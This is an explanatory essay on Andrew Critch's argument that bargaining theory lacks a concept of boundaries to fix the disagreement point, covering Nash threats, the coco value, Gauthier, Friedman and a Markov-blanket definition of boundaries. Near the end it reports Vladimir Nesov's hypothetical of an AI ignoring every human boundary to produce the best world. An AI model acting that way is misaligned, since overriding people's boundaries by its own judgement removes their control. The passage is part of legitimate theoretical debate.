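# Andrew Critch's argument that utility theory and bargaining theory lack a concept of boundaries

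## What do utility theory and bargaining theory leave undefined?

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, published on the online forum LessWrong on 26 July 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory do not specify what each party falls back on if talks fail. Economists need to specify these fallbacks before they can work out what deal two parties should reach. Critch argues that the boundaries of living systems, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a state's border, could help to specify them.

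### Utility functions and their free zero

Economists describe what a person wants with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by looking at choices between gambles. If someone's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, that person behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, meaning the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Roughly, as Nash restated them in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the conditions are that the person can compare any two prospects, the comparisons never run in a circle, preferences do not jump as the odds change smoothly, and swapping one part of a gamble for something equally good leaves the gamble equally good.

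This example uses cars, as Nash did to illustrate these prospects. Suppose someone prefers a Cadillac to a Buick and a Buick to no car, and is indifferent between a Buick for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of a Cadillac and a 20% chance of nothing. If no car has utility 0 and the Cadillac has utility 1, the Buick must have utility 0.8. If no car is instead assigned 50 and the Cadillac 150, the Buick must be 130. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does au + b for any b and any positive a. Changing b moves the zero and changing a alters the size of the unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit put different numbers on the same temperatures.

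In utility theory, no outcome has zero utility by nature. Critch emphasizes that nobody can tell which outcomes have zero utility for an agent by observing it in the real world.

### From many equilibria to one bargain

In game theory, each player has a utility function, the result depends on what everyone does, and an equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. There are often far too many equilibria. Under the folk theorems, sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them, because anyone who deviates can expect punishment later. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, started from the same problem. In their model, two players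 can sign binding contracts as they play, and a folk theorem still leaves open how much each player gets.

Bargaining theorists try to pick out one point from this mass. Nash's version needs two inputs. One is the set of utility pairs that the players could reach by agreeing, including by agreeing to toss a coin. The other is the disagreement point (d₁, d₂), the pair of utilities they get if they reach no agreement. Negotiators know each party's half of that pair as its BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement, among those that leave neither party worse off than its fallback, that maximises

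(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

the product of the two gains.

Nash derived the product from conditions that a reasonable solution ought to meet. The players should not settle for an agreement if another would make both better off. If their positions are alike, they should do equally well. If they would choose an agreement from a list, they should still choose it after other options are removed. To prove this, we can set both fallbacks at 0 and choose each player's unit so that the product is largest at the pair (1, 1). Every feasible pair then has a sum of at most 2, because mixing (1, 1) with a pair whose sum is higher would yield a larger product. We can therefore enlarge the list of options into a symmetrical square in which no pair sums to more than 2. The first two conditions select (1, 1) from the enlarged list, and by the third it remains the solution when the extra options are removed. Vohra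 and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend the formula to players who can form coalitions, and they too maximise a product of payoffs net of individual disagreement payoffs.

A small example shows how much the outcome depends on the fallback. A and B can share 100 if they agree, and their utility is linear in money. If they don't agree, A can take another offer worth 40 and B gets nothing. If A's share is x, the product of their gains is (x − 40)(100 − x), which is largest at x = (100 + 40 − 0)/2 = 70. A therefore gets 70 and B gets 30, which leaves each 30 better off than without a deal.

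Now suppose B can credibly threaten to spend 5 on destroying 30 of A's outside offer if the talks fail. The disagreement point moves from (40, 0) to (10, −5), so A's share becomes (100 + 10 + 5)/2 = 57.5 and B's becomes 42.5. B gets 12.5 more than before without spending or destroying anything. This gain is half the difference between the damage to A (30) and the cost to B (5), so any credible threat that would hurt A more than it would hurt B increases B's share.

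The chosen agreement doesn't depend on where zero falls on either player's utility scale. If we add 1,000 to all of A's utilities, the agreement that scored 70 now scores 1,070 and the fallback scores 1,040, so the gain is still 30. A's gains from the other agreements don't change either, so the same agreement is chosen. Multiplying A's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, which also leaves the choice unchanged. Nash set both players' utility from not cooperating at zero, which he thought natural because that prospect stands out from all the others in a bargaining situation.

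The free zero of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and the missing disagreement point are separate problems, though Critch's essay treats them as one, and its summary offers "zero point" and "disagreement point" as alternative names for what is missing. A natural zero for utility would not settle the disagreement point. In the example, utility is money and having no money is a natural zero, yet A still gets 70 or 57.5 depending on what would happen if bargaining broke down. Two bargainers who know what would happen can apply the formula with any zeros they like. The axioms leave open the choice of a fallback *outcome*. Treating the two problems as one matters little to the essay, since Critch goes on to discuss the fallback, but the gap lies in bargaining theory more than in the utility theory of the title.

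### Fallbacks that the players can move

In his 1950 paper, Nash closed the gap by considering only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. In his worked example, Bill and Jack barter small goods. The solution has Bill trade a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which gains Bill 12 units of utility and Jack 5. If they fail to agree, each keeps what he had, and the assumption rules out threats such as Jack threatening to break Bill's bat.

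Critch points out that outside such examples, what people get after a failed negotiation can depend heavily on how they behaved during it. If someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business meeting, the other party may go to the police instead of going home, which leaves the threatener with a much worse fallback. A constant "walk-away price" makes sense only if something protects each party's fallback.

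Nash saw the limitation early, and his 1953 paper *Two-Person Cooperative Games* extended the theory to situations in which threats matter by letting the players choose the disagreement point themselves. Each player first declares a threat, a strategy to carry out if the talks fail, and the payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution then determines the agreement. Since both players foresee how the agreement will be determined, each picks the threat that will bring the best final share, even if it would be unpleasant to carry out.

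The final agreement always lies on the frontier where one player can gain only at the other's expense, so the choice of threats is a straight contest, and Nash proved that it has a single pair of equilibrium payoffs. In the example with 100 to share, B will make the threat. If A has a matching one (spend 5 to cost B 30), A will make it too. The possibilities are then:

| If the talks fail | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's share | B's share |
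|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither does any harm | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| B carries out a threat | 10 | −5 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Both carry out threats | 5 | −35 | 70 | 30 |

Matching threats cancel out, and the shares return to 70 and 30. But if bargaining broke down, the pair would now lose 130 in gains, up from 60.

Once the talks have failed, carrying out the threat leaves B at −5 instead of 0, so A has reason to doubt that B would do it. Nash's model therefore needs the players to be bound to their threats. Abreu and Pearce's *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* acknowledges that enforcement is a problem in that one-off setting, but finds it much less of a problem when the game continues over time. Their 2007 article had already given a reason to take the threat solution seriously. It supposes that each player might, with some small probability, be a stubborn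 type who follows a set plan of demands and actions. Ordinary players then benefit from imitating a stubborn type, and a war of attrition follows. As the probability that a player is really stubborn shrinks towards zero, the payoffs converge on those of Nash's threat model, provided that binding contracts are available and that one possible type on each side plays Nash's recommended threat. So in this class of games, game theorists can select among the many outcomes the folk theorem allows, and the resulting division depends on threats.

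### The coco value

Critch mentions one more candidate in an aside. The "coco" value (short for cooperative–competitive) does without a fixed disagreement point. It needs only the table of what each player gets from each combination of actions, plus the ability to make side payments. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, explain it with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. There are 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1, and if they choose the same spot they split the customers evenly. Their daily profits, with vendor 1's listed first, are:

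| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Left to themselves, both vendors go to the beach and make $400 in total. If vendor 2 went to the airport instead, they would make $680.

The coco value comes from splitting the table into two games, a team game and a contest. In the team game, each vendor gets half of the joint profit in every cell, so both want the cell with the largest total, which gives each of them $340. In the contest, vendor 1 gets half of the difference between the two profits and vendor 2 loses the same amount. Vendor 1 does best by going to the beach and vendor 2 loses least by going there too, so vendor 1 gains $100 and vendor 2 loses $100. Adding the results of the two games gives vendor 1 $440 and vendor 2 $240. To reach these amounts, vendor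 1 works the beach and pays vendor 2 $160 to stay at the airport.

*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) gives a compact formula for the same thing and credits it to Lloyd Shapley. Let s be the largest total that the players can earn together and d the value of the contest over the difference in their payoffs. The players then get s/2 + d/2 and s/2 − d/2. For A and B, s is 100. Without threats, d is 40 and the shares are 70 and 30. With B's threat, d is 15 and the shares are 57.5 and 42.5, as before. The results match because all the major solutions with variable threats coincide when the players can pay each other, as Kalai and Kalai's longer article, *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, explains. The contest in the coco value has the same role as Nash's threat stage.

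### Very large stakes

Critch set coco aside because it assumes transferable utility, which he took to require comparisons between one person's utility and another's. In the comments under the essay, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, called this a minor mistake. Coco needs money or something like it, in amounts small enough that each player's utility is roughly linear in it, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a dollar makes one player happier than the other. Wentworth seems right, and Nash made much the same point in 1950. He wrote that when utility is roughly linear over the sums at stake, players can measure their gains in money, and his solution gives them equal profits.

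Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, replied that the condition fails in the games that matter most. His example was superintelligent AI systems deciding what to do with the "cosmic endowment", meaning all the resources that civilisation could ever reach. With so many resources, few agents would value the last unit as much as the first. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that their solution is for risk-neutral players who can make binding agreements with side payments. Wentworth agreed with Kokotajlo but guessed that coco would still work under weaker conditions, perhaps needing linearity only at the margin. Kokotajlo answered that he hoped Wentworth was wrong, but did not say why.

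The guess was a good one. A day after Critch's essay appeared, Diffractor (2022) published the extension in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, which applies the approach behind the coco value even when the stakes are too large for the simple formula. The method starts from any agreement in which neither player can gain unless the other loses. Close to that agreement, the players can trade a little of one's utility for a little of the other's at a definite rate, say three units of Bob's for one of Alice's. The method uses this rate to convert both utilities into an imaginary currency, computes the coco value and converts back. The result usually differs from the starting agreement and may even be unattainable. The solution is an agreement for which the result is the same as the starting point, so no one owes anyone anything and it doesn't matter that the currency is imaginary. John Harsanyi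 had found the same solution by another route in 1963 and proved that it exists, under assumptions that Diffractor considers moderately restrictive but probably removable. When refusal has a fixed outcome, the solution reduces to the Nash bargaining solution.

### The price of harm

Diffractor ended the derivation by warning against its result, because the solution rewards players for being able to hurt one another. That warning may explain Kokotajlo's hope. In an example from Diffractor's follow-up post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a player acquires a way to harm the opponent that costs nothing to use. If the opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid the harm, the player can demand $500 for not using it.

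Kohlberg and Neyman treat this as an advantage, since it lets them estimate how much a "spoiler" can extract. If a large number of people need a regulator's approval before they can produce anything, the regulator's position is worth 25% of everything they produce. If they need the approval of two regulators, the two positions together are worth 42%, and if either one's approval is enough, 8.5%. When blocking approval for no good reason carries an expected penalty equal to a fraction c of the lost output, the value of the position is multiplied by (1 − c)², so an expected penalty of half the lost output cuts the regulator's 25% to about 6%. This is plausible as a description of corruption but less attractive as a rule for how agents *ought* to divide things.

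Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, doesn't think this revulsion counts against the solution as an ideal. Kosoy replied to Diffractor that it comes from empathy, which belongs in the players' utility functions anyway, and from morality, which reflects bargains that people have already struck.

Diffractor traced the problem to one of Kalai and Kalai's axioms, that an extra option can never lower a player's value. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, a driver who cannot steer has an advantage because the other has to swerve, so gaining the option to steer makes that driver worse off. Diffractor dropped the axiom and proposed that the fallback should itself be an equilibrium. After a breakdown, each player must make their best response at that point, rather than do something chosen because the other side fears it. B would then never pay 5 to destroy A's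 property for no return, the fallback would stay at (40, 0), and A would get 70. One commenter objected that an agent able to commit to a policy in advance would still have reason to commit to the harsher one.

Diffractor named a different weakness: a game can have many such equilibria, and the proposal includes no rule for choosing among them. In the example, if B lost nothing by destroying the 30, B would be indifferent between destroying it and not, both fallbacks would qualify, and A's share could be 70 or 55. If B could take the 30 instead of destroying it, B would do so after any breakdown, without needing to threaten anything. The fallback would then be (10, 30), and A would get 40 of the 100 despite having started with the better alternative.

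## How would boundaries supply the missing fallback, and is the concept needed?

In the last example, B could take 30 of A's 40 because nothing prevented it. Critch wants bargaining theorists to ask what prevents this in real negotiations, and his answer is the boundaries of living systems.

### What Critch means by a boundary

Critch defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. His examples are a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. The layer must mark a real division that doesn't depend entirely on the living system's own judgement, so a family can't extend its boundary around the whole street just by claiming the street.

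Critch distinguishes boundaries from social norms in general, though some norms exist to maintain a boundary. In one of his examples, Alex wants to hug his boss in a culture where people ask before touching each other. The boss's personal space is the boundary, and asking permission is the protocol for crossing it. A dress code is also a norm, but it doesn't obviously keep anything in or out.

Critch's idea is closest to the "Cartesian boundary" of Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher who models an agent as a set of options that combine with the environment's options to determine what happens. Critch considers the two concepts almost exactly the same. But Garrabrant's theory assumes a fixed line between agent and environment, while Critch wants boundaries that can stretch, leak or move. He also wants the concept to cover living systems that hardly behave like agents, such as a country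 whose government is at odds with itself. Leaks matter for bargaining because, as one commenter pointed out, boundaries usually need holes to be useful, and two parties with completely closed boundaries could not trade.

Outsiders can find some of these boundaries more easily than others. A biologist can see a cell membrane under a microscope. Much of a national border is only a line on a map, and an observer would have to infer it from how guards, tax collectors and travellers behave.

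### The argument and the three tests

Critch doesn't set out his argument as premises, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Bargaining solutions such as Nash's need a disagreement point.
2. That point must not move with what happens in the talks.
3. It will stay still only if something protects each party's fallback.
4. The boundaries of living systems give such protection, and an observer can identify them from outside.

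If so, boundaries can help select the disagreement point. For example, two people who fail to agree can each go home. Critch thinks that norms such as "mind your own business" simplify bargaining everywhere else because they give each person a well-defined fallback.

Critch identifies the fallbacks in a particular case by asking three questions in order. First, does each party have a strong, physically identifiable membrane around it? If so, each can disengage and use its own resources inside. If not, does a social convention protect the membrane? If there is no convention, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's membranes behind a veil of ignorance, before they began to interact? The veil comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Critch suggests that parties who would have agreed may already have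 done so "acausally", meaning that each can work out what the other would accept without communicating.

If A's 40 is behind a fence that B cannot breach, the disagreement point returns to (40, 0), so A gets 70 and B gets 30. This holds whether B wanted to destroy the property or take it, so the fence also stops the theft that Diffractor's proposal allowed.

The fence can protect A's full share of 70 without making an attack impossible. If destroying 30 of A's property costs B an amount c, the disagreement point is (10, −c) and A's share is 55 + c/2. That reaches 70 when c is 30, so the fence only has to raise the cost of the attack from 5 to 30. Theft is harder to guard against, because B keeps what it takes. The disagreement point is then (10, 30 − c), and A's share is 40 + c/2, which doesn't reach 70 until c is 60. When c is between 30 and 60, B would lose by stealing, but a binding threat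 to steal would still get B a better deal.

The veil of ignorance supports boundaries less than one might expect. Suppose two people don't know which of them will be A and which will be B. If talks always succeed, they will have 100 to share whether or not B can threaten to destroy A's property, so each expects 50. If they care most about whoever ends up worse off, as Rawls thought they would, they should even prefer to allow the threat, because the worse-off party then gets 42.5 instead of 30.

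The case for protection is that talks sometimes fail. When they do, the pair is left with a total of 40 if A's property is safe, 5 if B carries out the threat, and −30 if both sides carry out threats. With a 10% chance of breakdown, each person behind the veil expects 47, 45.25 and 43.5 in these three cases. Protection would also save them whatever they would have spent on weapons. So they would probably agree to respect each other's membranes, but their reason would be that conflict is wasteful, which applies equally to property outside any membrane.

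### Courts and threats

Nash's threat model and the coco value both give definite answers when players can move their fallbacks, so the claim that the disagreement point must not move is too strong. Theorists don't need boundaries to get an answer, but they might want them for the more modest, still worthwhile aim of getting an answer that doesn't reward the ability to do harm.

In Critch's business meeting, the police protect the victim's fallback by making the threatener's fallback depend on what happens in the talks. A court could protect A's fallback from B in the same way, without a fence. If the court would fine B 25 for destroying A's property, the attack would cost B 30 in all, and threatening it would gain B nothing. If the court instead made B pay A 30 in compensation, the disagreement point after an attack would be (40, −35). A would then get 87.5, and B would do better not to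 make the threat.

Courts can also protect things that lie outside every boundary. Suppose A's outside offer comes from a third party, C. A fence around A's yard won't stop B from lying to C about A. If we count only what A has at home, and A has nothing of value there, the disagreement point becomes (0, 0) and A and B split the 100 equally. Many fallbacks in business also depend on a third party, since the alternative to one buyer or employer is usually another. Critch's second question allows for conventions, but he asks whether a convention protects the *membrane*, and a law against defamation protects A's dealings with C.

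### Gauthier's baseline

The philosopher David Gauthier faced the same gap decades earlier. He wanted to derive morality from a bargain among self-interested people, so he had to say where the bargaining starts. The economist James Buchanan had proposed starting from whatever people would hold after preying on each other and defending themselves for as long as they benefited from it. Buchanan tries to explain how property rights could emerge from self-interest without presuming that people begin as equals in *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). In *Morals by agreement* (1986), Gauthier rejects both that starting point and the threat point, and requires instead that nobody improve their own position by worsening someone else's. He calls this the proviso, after John Locke's condition that anyone who takes something from the commons must leave "enough, and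 as good" for others.

Gauthier objects to Buchanan that once predation stops, nobody gains by resuming it, so the threat to resume is not credible. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, gives the other half of Gauthier's reasoning, which is that if people reward a former predator for keeping the peace, the predator benefits from predation it no longer carries out, and others have a reason to start.

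To apply the proviso, we compare each person's outcome with what they could have expected in the other's absence. Without B, A would have had 40. B's threat uses A's loss to win a better deal, so the proviso excludes it and the disagreement point is (40, 0). The same reasoning excludes theft and lies told to C. B may still refuse to deal with A, because Gauthier distinguishes worsening someone's situation from failing to better it (Lehning 1990, *Right Constraints?*).

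Some harms count as violations under Critch's boundaries but not under Gauthier's baseline. In an example of Gauthier's that Torek repeats, someone living upstream dumps waste in a river. If the two neighbours have no other dealings, the polluter is no better off than if nobody lived downstream, so the pollution doesn't break Gauthier's proviso, even though it crosses the boundary of the neighbour's land.

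A fence also gives its owner more than the proviso does. Gauthier imagines an islander, Eve, who farms a plot intensively and asks the others to keep off it. He argues that the proviso supports her exclusive right to the land. Torek disagrees, because someone who takes part of Eve's crop and fully compensates her for her labour and her intended use has not made her worse off, even if she never agreed to the exchange. And if Eve's farming forced a neighbour onto poorer soil, Torek thinks the neighbour may take enough of her crop to make up the loss without paying her.

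Torek's objections seem right, and they point to an advantage of boundaries. People can usually agree on where a boundary such as a fence is, but Gauthier's test compares the actual world with one in which somebody is missing, and people will argue about what that world would have been like.

Gauthier also argues that rational people will accept the proviso only insofar as they expect to gain from cooperation, so someone with nothing to offer a stronger neighbour can't rely on it for protection.

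### Friedman's focal points

A commenter noticed that the idea resembles the economist David Friedman's account of property. In *A Positive Account of Property Rights*, Friedman (1994) asks why people respect property even where neither law nor morality explains it. His answer relies on Schelling points, which are outcomes that people settle on because they stand out from the alternatives. For example, two farmers of roughly equal strength in a place without law would both gain by agreeing who owns what. They could draw the line in countless places, but if a stream runs between their farms, they will probably choose the stream. If one farmer later demands a small tribute, the other can credibly refuse even if fighting would be worse than paying, because giving up the one line that stands out would leave no natural limit to the next demand.

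This supplies a step that Critch's argument needs. Deterrence alone doesn't favour the defender, since B can commit to attacking the 40 as easily as A can commit to defending it. Friedman argues similarly that a person could want a reputation for carrying out extortion as easily as one for enforcing contracts. A line that both sides recognise removes this symmetry. In *A Positive Account of Rights* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Friedman gives the example of territorial animals, which fight more desperately the further a trespasser comes in. A fight to the death would usually be a loss even for the winner, so the trespasser retreats, with no court or police involved.

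But in Friedman's account, any line that both sides find conspicuous will do, even one like a stream, which isn't the membrane of a living system. That is a serious challenge to the need for Critch's concept.

One reply draws on Friedman himself, who calls a person's body "natural property" because its owner can move it by an act of will, while everyone else has to use force or threats. This difference in control exists before any convention. A stream or a round number, by contrast, stands out only to people who classify things in similar ways. Friedman expects violence to be especially likely where cultures meet, because the two sides don't see the same lines as natural. If almost any observer can recognise the boundary of a living system, that boundary should be a good focal point where cultures meet.

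The reply is more convincing for skin than for national borders. Britain fought for the Falkland Islands in 1982 at a cost far beyond what the islands were worth, which fits Friedman's theory of commitment well. But Argentina did not accept that the islands were British, so the boundary did not prevent the war.

### Whether the concept was missing

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments under Critch's essay that much academic work already has the concept. Kulveit cited the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory of life and the brain treats the boundary between an organism and its surroundings as central, and research on autopoiesis, the process by which a living system produces and maintains itself. Kulveit agreed that the idea is less common in economics and game theory. Critch accepted the references and replied that he had meant only that the concept is missing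 from the axioms of those two fields, and that these other ideas have not adequately reached them.

That answer is fair about the axioms but less convincing about the wider fields, since Buchanan, Gauthier and Friedman had all tried to explain where bargainers' starting points come from. Critch adds the proposal to look for the starting point in the physical and informational structure of the parties.

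### Boundaries that give the wrong fallback

Some separations don't protect anyone. One commenter gave the example of two social groups that are isolated only because they happen not to talk. Nobody maintains the separation, so nothing would stop one group from interfering with the other if a dispute began. Critch's example specifies a *sustained* separation, which helps exclude such cases, but an observer who sees only that two groups have no contact can't tell whether either would defend the separation.

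Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, raise a different difficulty. They descend from free-living bacteria and still have their own membranes, but most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus and they can't survive outside the cell. It is unclear whether there is still a boundary in Critch's sense between the cell and its mitochondria, or whether they are now one living system. Even if there is a boundary, it doesn't give a mitochondrion a viable fallback. People can be in a similar position. A worker whose employer owns the only housing and the only shop in town has a very poor fallback, even though the boundary of the worker's skin is intact.

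Boundaries also nest. A person may live in a household within a state, each with its own boundary, so someone has to decide which of them can leave the negotiation. Ray and Vohra's theory allows groups as well as individuals to leave, but it doesn't identify which groups are living systems.

Another commenter objected that some boundaries, such as bad patents or borders, deserve to be overridden. Critch could exclude patents, since a patent restricts what other people do on their own premises and doesn't enclose its owner, but he can't exclude borders because his list of boundaries includes them.

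The underlying problem is that a boundary protects whatever is inside it, however it got there. Suppose B took 30 from A last year and has since built a strong fence around it. The disagreement point is now (10, 30), and A gets 40 of the 100. If both sides had respected the boundaries of a year ago, A would have got 70. A rule that respects boundaries as they stand when talks begin therefore gives everyone a reason to seize things beforehand. Friedman can accept this because he sets out to explain behaviour, and he acknowledges that billions of people respect property claims that are arbitrary or clearly unjust. This is harder for Critch to accept because he hopes boundaries will help show how agents *should* reach agreements. His veil of ignorance might rule out stolen property, but only if the parties would have agreed to look at how each side acquired what it has, in which case that history,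 rather than the boundary, would be the reason for excluding it.

### Bargaining at each line of retreat

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, built on Critch's point that parties can affect each other's fallbacks, suggesting that the fallback may itself contain a further bargain. The parties first try to agree without crossing any boundaries. If they fail, the conflict escalates and they bargain again from tighter, less comfortable boundaries. This may repeat until the agents can no longer judge how good or bad the outcomes are. Nesov considers pushing another agent past that limit the worst violation, but not necessarily the worst outcome. He thinks an AI could in principle ignore every human boundary and still produce the best possible world for humanity, though this is almost certainly impossible in practice.

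Many disputes unfold as the proposal describes, but it doesn't make weak boundaries more useful to parties who can see ahead. Suppose A keeps 10 in a strong house and the other 30 in a yard with a flimsy fence. If the first talks fail, B takes the 30 at no cost and they bargain again from (10, 30), which gives A 40 and B 60. Since both can foresee this outcome, it is their real alternative to agreeing in the first round, and A gets only 40 in that round too. If breaking the fence costs B c, A gets 40 + c/2, the same as in a single round of bargaining under threat. The outer boundary matters more when neither side knows how the next stage would go, because it gives them a recognisable place to stop and talk before they find out.

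## Can a boundary be defined mathematically?

Critch's argument works only if outsiders can tell where a party's boundary is, since bargainers who disagree about the boundary will also disagree about the fallback. *Part 1* describes boundaries informally and gives examples, but it doesn't give a test an observer could apply. Critch proposed a definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, published in October 2022.

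### Four parts of the world

Critch treats the world as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present state and chance. He divides the complete state of the world into four non-overlapping parts: the viscera V, the active boundary A (through which the system acts), the passive boundary P (through which it perceives) and the environment E. In this section, A is the active boundary and no longer one of the bargainers.

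A paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims in ponds, might divide up like this:

| Part | In a paramecium | What may directly affect its next state |
|---|---|---|
| Viscera (V) | The inside of the cell | V, A, P |
| Active boundary (A) | The beating hairs that move it | V, A, P |
| Passive boundary (P) | The receptors on its surface | A, P, E |
| Environment (E) | The water and everything else | A, P, E |

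With a perfect boundary, the outside affects the viscera only through P, and the viscera affect the outside only through A. Critch calls the boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, leave the variables on either side of it with no further information about each other. Critch's version is directed because influence goes in and out through separate channels, and approximate because real boundaries leak.

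Kulveit had already pointed Critch to Friston's work, and Critch later found an almost identical division in a 2022 book by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston. The three assume that an organism minimises "free energy", which is roughly how much its sensations surprise it. Critch instead thinks that many organisms settle for what is good enough, and that they exist because they tend to keep themselves going as decision-makers.

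### Measuring the leaks

Let V, A, P and E be the four parts now, and V′, A′, P′ and E′ the same parts one step later. At each step,

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

The conditional mutual information I(X ; Y | Z) is the average number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. So infiltration is what the environment reveals about the system's next state to an observer who already knows the system's present state, including everything on its passive boundary. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction. A scanner that read people's thoughts before they spoke or moved would cause exfiltration.

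For example, suppose the environment contains a single bit, a fair coin tossed again at each step and independent of V, A and P. The viscera also contain one bit, and the active boundary does not depend on the coin.

- If V′ copies P, the coin reveals nothing more about V′, and infiltration is 0. This is true even if P recorded the previous toss, so the system can learn about every toss, slightly late, without any infiltration.
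- If V′ copies the coin directly, an observer who knows only V, A and P can do no better than guess. Seeing the coin removes all the uncertainty, so infiltration is 1 bit.
- If V′ copies the coin with an 11% chance of error, seeing the coin still leaves −0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.5 bits of uncertainty. Infiltration is then about 0.5 bits.

Critch combines the values from each step into a single number for the whole history, for example by taking their average or their maximum. The choice matters because an average could make a single fatal wound look negligible. If 1 bit leaks in at only one of 1,000 steps, the maximum is 1 bit but the average is 0.001 bits.

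### A rule that keeps describing the system

Critch also requires that the boundary and viscera together make decisions that keep the system going. He represents these decisions as a rule that takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for V′ and A′. The rule might maximise expected utility or produce a merely adequate result, as long as it does not use E as an input. Its description error measures how badly it predicts what the system does, not how well the system chooses.

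If a rule has no error at any step, the system's next state depends only on V, A and P. E then gives no further information about that state, so infiltration is zero. One of the error measures Critch suggests, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the extra surprise that comes from using the wrong probabilities. With this measure, infiltration at any step equals the smallest error that any rule could achieve. For instance, when V′ copies the coin directly, the best rule gives each value a probability of 50%, and its error is 1 bit.

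In Critch's account, an organism survives as long as the same rule keeps describing it reasonably well. Its choices must therefore not wreck its boundary, and its surroundings must be hospitable enough. Critch admits that this is somewhat circular, because the system has to preserve its particular way of making decisions.

*Understanding agency through Markov blankets* gives a rock as an example of something that has a fairly clear boundary but isn't sensibly described as an agent. Critch's condition seems to exclude rocks because he talks about decisions, but his mathematics doesn't exclude them. The rule "stay almost exactly as you are" could describe a rock very well for millions of years, and the formulas don't distinguish a decision from any other change of state.

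### What the bits miss

Infiltration can fail to measure harm that enters through the proper channel. Suppose someone eats poisoned food, and we count the mouth and the lining of the gut as passive boundary. By the time the poison affects anything further in, it is already part of P, so E adds no further information and infiltration is zero. Infiltration rises only after the victim has died and the body has begun to decay. A lie also enters through the proper channel, and because it needn't damage the boundary, it may never register as infiltration.

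A great deal can also cross a boundary without violating it. Critch imagines two paramecia that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each opens up in accordance with its own decision rule, so he doesn't count this as a violation. Critch explains the distinction between crossing and violation only in words, though it matters more for bargaining than the number of bits that cross, since a sale and a theft can move the same goods over the same fence.

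Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, said in a conversation reported in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* that he wanted a mathematical definition of trying not to violate another agent's boundary. He knew of no framework that would provide one, but saw no fundamental reason why it couldn't exist.

### Choosing the four parts

The measures also depend on how an observer labels the parts. If we count the coin that V′ copies as part of P instead of E, infiltration drops from 1 bit to 0. Moving part of the environment into the passive boundary can never raise infiltration, and it doesn't affect exfiltration, because the exfiltration formula treats P and E together. Likewise, moving viscera into the active boundary can't raise exfiltration and doesn't affect infiltration. An observer who looked only for the lowest scores could therefore label the whole world as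 boundary. Critch says that the environment should mainly control P, but that condition doesn't exclude the coin.

Scott Garrabrant doubted the split between active and passive parts of the boundary in *Part 3a*. His own model of an agent and its environment, the Cartesian frame, resembles Critch's definition. He suggested defining the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment. These parts could overlap. A similar preference for the smallest boundary that works would stop it from spreading over the whole world, although a coin wired directly to the viscera would still count as part of the boundary.

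Critch replied that he could divide the boundary into many small features and use the Shapley value to decide whether V or E controls each one more. The Shapley value divides credit for a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could be added. Suppose V alone explains 60% of the variation in a feature, E alone explains 20%, and together they explain all of it. V adds 60 points if it is counted first and 80 if it is counted second, so it gets 70% of the credit and the feature belongs to the active boundary.

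This doesn't always settle which side controls a feature. Suppose a feature shows whether an inner coin and an outer coin match. Neither coin predicts the feature by itself, but together they determine it, so V and E get 50% each. Garrabrant expected some parts of a boundary to seem controlled by both sides or by neither, and found a forced split too approximate for his taste.

Garrabrant and Critch also disagreed about how broadly to use the word "boundary". Garrabrant wanted to keep it for divisions of physical space. In a reply to Garrabrant's post *Boundaries vs Frames*, Critch wrote that it should also cover social boundaries. These are hard to express in terms of particles, but he claims they can often be expressed as Markov blankets in a more abstract space. The broader use fits the examples in *Part 1*, but it also gives two observers more ways to disagree.

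### Agents that move

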